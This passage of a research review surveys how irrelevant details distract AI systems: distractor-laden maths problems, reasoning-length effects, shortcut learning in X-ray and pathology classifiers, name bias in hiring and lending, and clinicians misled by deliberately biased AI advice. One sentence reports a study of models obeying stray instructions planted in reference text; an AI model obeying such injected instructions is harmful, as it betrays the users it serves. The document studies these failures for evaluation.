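Shi and colleagues also report that Codex solved every altered version of only 6% of the problems. That measure is strict because they tested about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

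In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave models math problems containing irrelevant clauses that seem to matter. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

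| Model | Correct, ordinary problems | Correct, with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The models' answer to the kiwi problem is off by exactly the irrelevant number, so they gave weight to a fact that should have had none, which is close to overweighting. Dilution has no clear counterpart in these problems, because arithmetic has no starting estimate for the answer to move back towards.

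Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning. In many school problems, a clause like the one about small kiwis does call for subtraction. But the wording of some of their problems would make a careful reader hesitate too. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and both o1 models subtracted the donated items. The donation does not change the price, but the question makes it a condition. As in the experiments on dilution in people, a reader may reasonably assume that the writer mentioned it for a reason. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made children and some adults less accurate.

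### Choosing the wrong operation

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for where in a model this error occurs. The original problems with irrelevant clauses were never public, so they wrote new ones and tested the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. Their measurements suggest that the model works in four stages, stripping away the story, choosing the operations, inserting the numbers and then calculating.

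To find the layers where the model chooses its operations, the researchers paired problems that differed by a single operation and copied the model's internal representation of one question into its run on the other. Copying at any layer before the 22nd had the full effect on the answer, but by layer 36 the effect had shrunk to about a fifth. Between those layers, the model had evidently used the question to work out which operations to perform.

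Irrelevant clauses disrupted this planning stage. In the kiwi problem, the model would plan a subtraction before inserting the number five. Strengthening a group of attention heads that counteracted the wrong plan corrected about half of the failures. Switching off the relevant heads made the model fail on problems it normally solves, so developers cannot simply remove the parts that the distractor affects. Qu and Gomes's results also weaken the claim that such errors prove an absence of reasoning, because the model followed an orderly procedure in which irrelevant information easily disrupted one step.

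### Newer models and closer distractors

Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models with three kinds of distractor: a random document, an unrelated chat history, and a passage that another model wrote to resemble the question. The table gives the results on a 2025 American mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Resembling passage |
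|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |

The competition has only 30 problems, so most of the losses for Gemini and gpt-oss amount to one or two problems. Gemini's strength in mathematics evidently did not carry over to a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, where a random document lowered its score from 70.2% to 66.3% and a lookalike passage halved it to 35.2%.

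Lee and colleagues report that performance fell by as much as 80%, but this figure depends on their use of the harmonic mean to average 11 benchmarks. A single very low score can dominate a harmonic mean, and the model with the 80% loss, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 10.2% to 0.8% on one test of tool use. With an ordinary average, the losses are smaller but still large. The small DeepSeek-R1 model fell from about 48% to 27%, a loss of 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss is 29% instead of 38%.

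Models do much better when the irrelevant material has nothing in common with the question. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models a chain of four rules, such as "if A then B", with random strings in place of the letters. The models had to say whether the last item followed from the first. The researchers then mixed in up to 128 rules about other strings. Six models, including Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, were right in all 20 trials with 128 irrelevant rules. Three others scored 80%, and a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters fell to 65% with only 64. With only 20 trials, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%.

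Models can also ignore relevant information. In another part of the experiment, Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a middle step of the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. The seven models without reasoning training almost never gave that answer, and the nine reasoning models gave it in 7.5% to 72.5% of trials. Some of the models that disregarded 128 useless rules therefore also disregarded the contradictory statement. The scoring is disputable because the instructions did not specify how to answer if the statements conflicted.

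### Does longer reasoning help?

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 steadier when Zhang and colleagues added invented words to its questions. On the problems with irrelevant clauses, o1-preview, which reasons at length, lost less accuracy than GPT-4o. But in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which models perform worse when they reason for longer. One type of question states that you have an apple and an orange, then gives up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code, before asking how many fruits you have.

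Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the probability questions, perhaps partly because it wrote less. The models' written reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently to use everything in the question.

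The researchers studied the effect of reasoning length by telling models how much to reason and, separately, by collecting five answers to each question and ranking them from shortest to longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but it showed no such decline when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. The ranking alone cannot establish that long reasoning causes errors, since a model that is already confused may write more. The evidence is stronger for Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy fell with both methods.

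Gema and colleagues also gave models a task similar to the grade-prediction experiments on people. The models predicted the grades of 500 students from their study time, sleep, stress and other habits. Unlike Tetlock and Boettger, Gema and colleagues had the students' actual grades, so they could measure errors directly. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate.

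The error was to give weak details too much weight and a strong one too little, much like that of the students who expected to defend their predictions and found a meaning in Robert's tennis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also became less accurate with more reasoning, but Qwen3-32B improved and several others showed no clear trend. Giving the models 8 or 16 example students with their grades largely corrected the problem, because the examples contained evidence about which habits mattered.

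Training a model to reason can make it more sensitive to irrelevant parts of an image. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added accurate but irrelevant content to 506 images from existing tests, and people checked that the correct answers had not changed. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, while its reasoning version lost 4.0. Five reasoning models built from the older Qwen2.5-VL lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the original. Blur, noise and similar damage affected the reasoning and ordinary versions about equally, so the larger losses were not just due to generally weaker image perception.

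GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, and the older GPT-4o's fell from 76.7% to 69.2%. GPT-5 mentioned the irrelevant content in 53% of its wrong answers but only 9% of its right ones, which suggests that the content contributed to its errors. Its drop amounts to about 18 questions, but the test had no neutral edits of similar size for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to ordinary instability in the model's answers. GPT-5 is the newest commercial model in these mathematical and visual tests, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

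The models Lee and colleagues tested reasoned for longer but less accurately when the distractor resembled the question. This may explain why reasoning helps in some experiments and hurts in others, since each additional step is another chance to use the distractor. By contrast, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that long, unrelated context makes models write considerably less reasoning than they would for the same problem alone. A probability statement in a counting question looks more like part of the problem than an unrelated document does, so it gives a model more to reason about.

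The type of model also matters. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) describes tests of whether models obey stray instructions inside a reference text. Turning reasoning on made standard Qwen3 models, with up to about 32 billion parameters, more likely to fail, but it helped all three "mixture-of-experts" versions, which use only part of the network for each token. With reasoning off, larger Qwen3 models were more easily distracted than smaller ones.

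### Filtering and training

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) suggests that removing only some distractors before the model sees them does little to help. The researchers began with about 131,000 tokens of irrelevant passages, of which 80% closely resembled useful ones and 20% were random. Accuracy improved as they cut the text to 47,000 tokens, but by almost the same amount whichever kind they removed, so most of the gain came from shortening the text. Removing the close distractors had a clear advantage only when almost none of them remained, which would be hard to achieve with a real filter.

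Another approach is to train models on distracting material. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems with a controlled number of irrelevant facts. Models trained on problems with strong distractors performed better, including on problems unlike those in the training data.

Lee and colleagues went further and rewarded part of the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A model rewarded only for correct answers receives the same reward whether it found the right passage, already knew the answer or guessed. During training, the model receives a question, a distractor and sometimes a useful hint. It must copy or paraphrase any useful information into a marked section of its reasoning, which a second model checks against the true source. With this added reward, the proportion of reasoning that followed the distractor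 fell steadily during training.

The small Qwen model gained more on closely related distractors than a larger one with 30 billion parameters, which improved only from 41.6 to 44.4. The published average for the small model with random documents, 55.5, is too high. The 11 individual scores give a harmonic mean of 44.7, so the gain over the untrained model was about 25%, not 55%. The method appears to work, but most of the evidence for a large benefit comes from small models.

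### A war crimes appeal

Law provides another way to establish that a fact is irrelevant, because legal rules limit what a judge may consider. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with an earlier precedent and whether the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically. Only the precedent was legally relevant to whether the conviction should stand. It had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the portrayal of the defendant had a large one, although the judges did not mention the portrayal in their written reasons.

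In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o in place of the 31 judges. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The researchers also tried and failed to make the model respond to sympathy as the judges had. This is the clearest case of a language model ignoring an irrelevant fact better than professionals did. The Mount Sinai experiment found the opposite, with models following suggestive details more often than clinicians did.

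This result still comes from a single case. Posner and Saran explain in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that the case came from the real tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, so GPT-4o's training data may have included material about it or about the published experiment. Spamann and Klöhn had also chosen a weak precedent, which GPT-4o followed very strongly. GPT-4o may therefore have been right to ignore the defendant's character but wrong about how much the precedent should count.

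Some lawyers would also dispute that sympathy is an error. A newspaper column that appears in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the result may reveal the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. Judges sometimes bend a rule because applying it would be unjust, and a tool that never did so would make the law harsher in those cases. Posner himself thinks that AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

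Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for 61 federal judges in an earlier experiment. This gap is limited evidence about the effect of irrelevant facts, because the earlier experiment found no evidence that sympathy for one side influenced the judges, who departed from the law for some other reason.

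### Names on job applications

An applicant's name is no evidence of skill, but employers respond to it. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how language models respond to names that signal a candidate's race or gender. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated matched candidates almost equally. They then added ordinary details about the employer, such as its name, a description of its culture from a careers page and a demand to be highly selective. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men, despite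 instructions against bias.

The added text was the same for every candidate, so it could not be evidence for one over another, but it changed how much the names mattered. An auditor who tested only the simple prompt would have approved a tool that discriminated in use. Removing the signals for race and gender from the models' internal representations worked better, keeping the differences below 2.5%.

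The order in which a model sees job applications can affect its choice more than the applicants' names. Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between pairs of equally qualified candidates and swapped the names between the two CVs. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time, but chose the first candidate in the prompt nearly two thirds of the time. A recruiter could detect this order effect by running each comparison in both orders.

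These experiments do not show whether names influence models less than they influence recruiters. The models and the employers evaluated different applications, and they were biased in opposite directions.

### Company names and loan applications

Investors use language models to judge whether news about a company is good or bad. The company's name may skew this judgment if the model's general associations with the company affect how it interprets the headline. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) tested this by replacing company names in headlines with neutral labels and simulating trades based on GPT-3.5's sentiment scores.

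Removing the names made the simulated trades more profitable even for headlines from the period covered by GPT-3.5's training data. For those headlines, the names could also have given the model an unfair advantage, because it might have recalled what happened to the company's shares afterwards. The distraction must therefore have outweighed any benefit from recall. The effect was strongest for large companies, which were presumably covered most in the training data.

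Profit is an indirect measure of whether the model understood a headline, since share prices move for many other reasons. In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) measured the scores directly, comparing those for Japanese financial texts with and without the company's name. They treated the difference as bias, but some of it may be justified, because a name can be informative. A billion-dollar fine is a disaster for a small company and a minor cost for a very large one, so a good analyst would sometimes change a score after learning the company's name.

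Lending has a clearer standard because American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) gave language models real mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher on average to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions largely eliminated the difference in approvals. Similar instructions stopped working in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment once the prompts became realistic, so a lender should test such instructions on complete loan files before relying on them.

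## What has been found in trained and deployed systems

In the experiments on medicine, mathematics, law and hiring, researchers chose and added the irrelevant material. Real data already contain irrelevant features, such as the metal token on an X-ray, and a model may learn to use them without anybody noticing. The best-documented cases come from medical images.

### How a pneumonia model learned the hospital

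The classifier that recognised hospitals, which Geirhos and colleagues used as an example of a shortcut, comes from *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

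Labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH. A pneumonia model trained on both sets could therefore reduce its errors by recognising which hospital an image came from, and training favours any feature that reduces errors. The hospital was easy to recognise, as a network trained to identify it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources. A metal token in the images helped, but removing it would not have solved the problem, because most small regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital on their own. Testing on new images from the same hospitals did not expose the shortcut, because those images had the same link between hospital and disease.

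Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, where knowing the hospital cannot help rank the patients. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the combined set. On X-rays from Indiana, the model scored 0.815.

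The hospitals differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so the researchers also built training sets that differed only in those rates. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
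| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

If pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, the hospital an X-ray came from has a likelihood ratio of 1 for pneumonia. If the rates are 0.1% at the NIH and 9.9% at the other hospital, the likelihood ratio for an X-ray from the NIH is about 0.02, which is stronger evidence than most symptoms provide.

The Indiana AUCs are harder to interpret. If a model shifted every Indiana patient's score by the same amount, the patients' ranking and the AUC would not change. The lower AUCs therefore suggest that the models had learned less about lungs, or that they treated chance features of the Indiana images as signs of one hospital or the other. However, only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for the AUCs of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

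A tool built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

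### Ink beside a mole

Doctors often mark suspicious moles with a violet surgical pen. Winkler and colleagues, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), tested how the ink affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 moles with and without ink, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

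| Photograph | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | False alarms, out of 107 harmless moles |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. It raised the network's estimates of the probability of melanoma, so the network was overweighting the ink. The researchers suspect that ink was more common in the training photographs of melanomas than in those of harmless moles.

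In a clinic, ink on a mole may be real evidence, since a doctor who marks a mole presumably finds it suspicious. But the doctor consults the tool for a second opinion, and if the tool responds to the ink, its output depends partly on the doctor's own judgment.

The cropped photographs also produced fewer false alarms than the photographs that never had ink, so something else in the surrounding skin, or the closer framing, must have affected the network too.

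### COVID-19 models with two sources of images

In 2020 several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reproduced their approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. All the COVID-19 cases came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many of them copied from journal articles, while nearly all the other X-rays came from the NIH. Any feature that distinguished the two collections therefore predicted the disease almost perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the usual techniques for correcting such links fail when the link is perfect, because the data contain no cases in which the disease and the source of the X-ray vary separately.

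The models had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the collections used in training and between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from elsewhere. DeGrave and his co-authors expected a smaller drop with a second dataset because all its images came from one region, but the performance of models trained on it fell just as much. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, did no better on outside images.

The team then swapped the left-right markers of two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. This lowered the model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the patient who had it from 10.00 to 4.37, which divides the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 was still about 99%, so the marker was only one of the features it used. Some of the others were probably genuine signs of disease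 in the lungs.

These models probably harmed few patients, if any. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

### Finding a shortcut and confirming it

Testers who insert distractors find only the weaknesses they think to test for. Few would have thought to invert an X-ray's colours, yet Mount Sinai's own data contained thousands of inverted X-rays. Studying real data can also show how often a misleading feature occurs and how much it reduces accuracy in practice, neither of which can be measured by Hong and colleagues' experiments with remarks about parrots.

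Comparisons between hospitals are much weaker evidence of what caused an error than experiments that alter one feature of a fixed image, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink. Mount Sinai's patients were older than the NIH's, and many were too ill to leave the ward. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Any of these differences could lower a model's accuracy at another hospital, but they stay constant when only one feature of an image changes.

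A model can perform well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that infers a patient's sex from the X-ray will seem to work at both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore used maps of influential pixels to look for suspicious features, then edited the images to check whether those features affected the output.

### Do current medical models still use shortcuts?

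Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain. A tool that detects the drain instead of the collapse will do well on treated patients but miss those who still need treatment. Oakden-Rayner and others found that an older neural network had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six newer models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. Five detected collapsed lungs better when the affected patients had drains. The sixth detected collapsed lungs no better than chance in the study's main dataset. Reliance on drains could plausibly explain the gap, but lungs that needed a drain may also have been easier to recognise as collapsed.

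In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on MedCLIP's internal representations to detect collapsed lungs. The final classifier's AUC was 0.840 on X-rays with chest drains and 0.812 on those without. The small gap is not very reassuring, because the group with drains included patients whose lungs had not collapsed, so a classifier that looked only for drains would gain nothing within that group. The drain labels are also doubtful. A program had marked 46% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung as showing a drain, which seems high, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected.

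The evidence is stronger in pathology, where models examine microscope images of tissue. Each laboratory's stains and equipment leave recognisable traces in its images. De Jong and colleagues tested ten large pathology models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). For nine of the ten, the medical centre an image came from could be predicted from the model's representation of it with 93% to 99% accuracy, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

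A model may represent the centre an image came from without using it to make a diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues make this point about patients' age, sex and race, which simple classifiers could also recover from the X-ray models. In the pathology study, however, the pattern of mistakes suggests that the centre did affect the diagnoses. When a classifier built on one of these models confused two types of cancer, the error could be traced to images of the wrong type from the same centre.

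Newer results are mixed. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the signatures of medical centres persist in current models. But Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve large pathology models withstood eleven realistic changes to images better than older networks did. Robustness increased with size only up to medium-sized models, which were about as robust as the largest.

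Some models take shortcuts that rely on real biology. Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied models that predict genetic features of a tumour from its appearance (*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*). Mutations in the BRAF gene, for instance, often accompany a more general pattern of DNA damage, so a model can predict the mutation by detecting that pattern. Accuracy fell substantially when the team tested the models only on tumours that shared the accompanying feature. On some tasks the models were just over 80% accurate, compared with about 75% from the tumour's grade alone, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026). Pathologists already assess the grade, so a doctor who treats the model's answer as separate evidence may count the grade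 twice.

Models that take both images and text can sometimes answer from the question alone. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes every time. On a group of questions where the finding was always present, always answering yes would score 100%, and a model that never received the images scored 91.8%.

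The researchers then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. A perfect system would change all of its correct answers if the new X-ray had the opposite label and none if it had the same label. The four systems that used the images changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the label was opposite and 18% to 26% when it was the same. Some of the changes with the same label may have occurred because the new X-ray was harder to read. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% with the opposite label and 13.6% with the same label, so its answers were unstable but hardly depended on whether the finding was present. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%.

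### Two inputs against 137 in the criminal courts

American courts use risk scores to help decide bail, sentencing and parole. One tool, COMPAS, had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a formula with two inputs, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS "with its 137 features".

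In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the tool's maker, disputes the figure of 137 inputs, saying that most of those items describe offenders' needs and are not used in the risk score. It also objects that the researchers did not test their formula on an independent sample. If the company is right about the inputs, the study compared a two-input formula with a tool that uses far fewer than 137.

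COMPAS's other inputs added little accuracy beyond age and convictions. Many of them may be informative alone but redundant once those two are known. If so, they are only weakly relevant in Kohavi and John's sense.

The result does not show that the additional inputs were harmful. Showing harm would require removing them from the same tool, refitting it on the same data and finding that its predictions improved. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), a later replication by Lin and colleagues, does not provide this evidence either. The researchers' own statistical model was right 68% of the time and COMPAS 65%, but they fitted their model to the data in question, which gave it an advantage over a commercial tool built for general use.

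Two equally accurate tools can also disagree about individuals. If each predicted correctly for 65% of defendants, they could give opposite predictions for as many as 70%, which would happen if they never made the same mistake. Only a perturbation test could show whether COMPAS's extra inputs make its scores unstable.

### Long records and notes written by AI

In 2022 Liu, Capurro, Nguyen and Verspoor studied how copied text in hospital records affected older language models. These models learned each prediction task from labelled notes, and repetition made the records differ from their training data. Liu and colleagues, summarising the study in their 2026 work on AI-written notes, say this lowered the models' performance.

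Current models seem to handle copied text better, but AI-written summaries slightly worsened their results in the 2026 experiment. To find out why, Liu and colleagues had a model reword copied notes without changing their content. The reworded notes caused no measurable harm, so the harm came from the content of the summaries rather than from AI-written prose itself.

The effect grew as the summaries took up more of the record, from 5% to 50%. At 50%, the rated accuracy of the final summary was 0.47 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than with the same amount of copied text. This difference is about half the ordinary variation between two summaries of the same record, so a doctor who read only one summary could not detect it. But it was consistent across many patients, and a measure of similarity to the doctor's own summary fell for all seven models tested.

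Unsupported diagnoses may be a more serious problem. When the researchers inserted a possible diagnosis that often accompanies the patient's main illness, five other models repeated it in 6% to 31% of cases. The usual measures of overall summary quality did not detectably change, so a hospital monitoring only those measures would miss the error.

The researchers simulated all of this using records from before language models existed, and they added the AI-written text in a single round. In a hospital, each new summary could draw on the previous one. Errors might then accumulate, or doctors might correct them.

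### When the extra information is real evidence

A hospital that shortens a model's input to remove irrelevant text may also remove evidence that matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, using the cases of 301 patients whose liver, lung or breast disease had been confirmed by surgery. They first gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 basic facts about the patient and a radiologist's description of the scan, then added the patient's main complaint or history, and finally the relevant laboratory results.

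The three models correctly diagnosed 64% to 68% of patients with liver disease when given the least information and 72% to 76% when given the most. Their accuracy did not follow this pattern for lung or breast disease. GPT-4o's correct lung diagnoses went from 68 to 64 to 66 out of 92 as the information increased, and DeepSeek-R1's correct breast diagnoses fell from 73 to 71 out of 108 between the shortest and longest versions.

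None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With about 100 patients per organ, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 8 percentage points, so the liver result doesn't settle whether more information helps. The small losses for lung and breast disease, two patients each, are even weaker evidence of distraction.

Earlier studies that used published quiz cases found that adding a patient's history significantly improved models' diagnoses, but quiz writers usually include a history because it helps solve the case. In routine care, the radiologist's description may already contain most of what distinguishes one disease from another, so the history and blood tests may add little. Their value also depends on the disease, so a hospital that trims its models' input the same way for every patient could remove useless text from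 one record and a decisive test result from another.

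## Trials of experts working with AI assistance

Hospitals buy tools to improve their doctors' decisions, so a tool's own accuracy is only part of what matters. If a tool diagnoses pneumonia because of a metal token, or malaria because of one line about a trip, the doctor may overrule it or adopt the error. The doctor may also pay less attention to information the tool never had, which can make the decision worse even if the tool's output is reasonable. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, mostly in medicine and with prepared cases rather than real patients.

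### Can clinicians spot a tool that relies on the wrong thing?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states on cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes. They saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a reasonably accurate model, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

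One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. For the model that relied on age, the heatmap highlighted bones, which lose density with age, rather than the lungs. The accuracy figures in the table are the baseline accuracy plus the published changes.

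| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

Each case required three judgments, so the biased predictions caused about one extra wrong judgment in every three cases. The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may help a little, but they did not protect clinicians from most of the harm.

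The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases patients did not have. Old age is probably weak evidence of pneumonia, so the model was overweighting it, and clinicians repeated the error in their diagnoses.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and expected participants to notice. But a heatmap shows only a location, so the clinician has to work out that highlighted bones mean the model is estimating age, and that age is a poor reason for the diagnosis. The participants were also fairly young (median age 34) and answered an online survey. Specialists who read X-rays every day might have noticed more.

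Bad AI advice may be more persuasive when it points to a location. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a study suggesting that doctors rely too much on AI when it marks a specific area of an X-ray. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which heatmaps added little to good advice. The 35 neurosurgeons in it read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

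Written explanations have done better, at least in some formats. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved their accuracy most, whereas a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist can check each step of the reasoning against the case, but this works only if the reasoning reflects what determined the model's answer, which it does not always do.

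### Following flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult the AI, unlike the clinicians in the Michigan study, who saw the predictions whether they wanted them or not. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny. In mid-2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

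Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

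The loss was probably much larger than 14 points in the three cases with flawed advice, averaging 28 points if the errors made no difference in the three cases with sound advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

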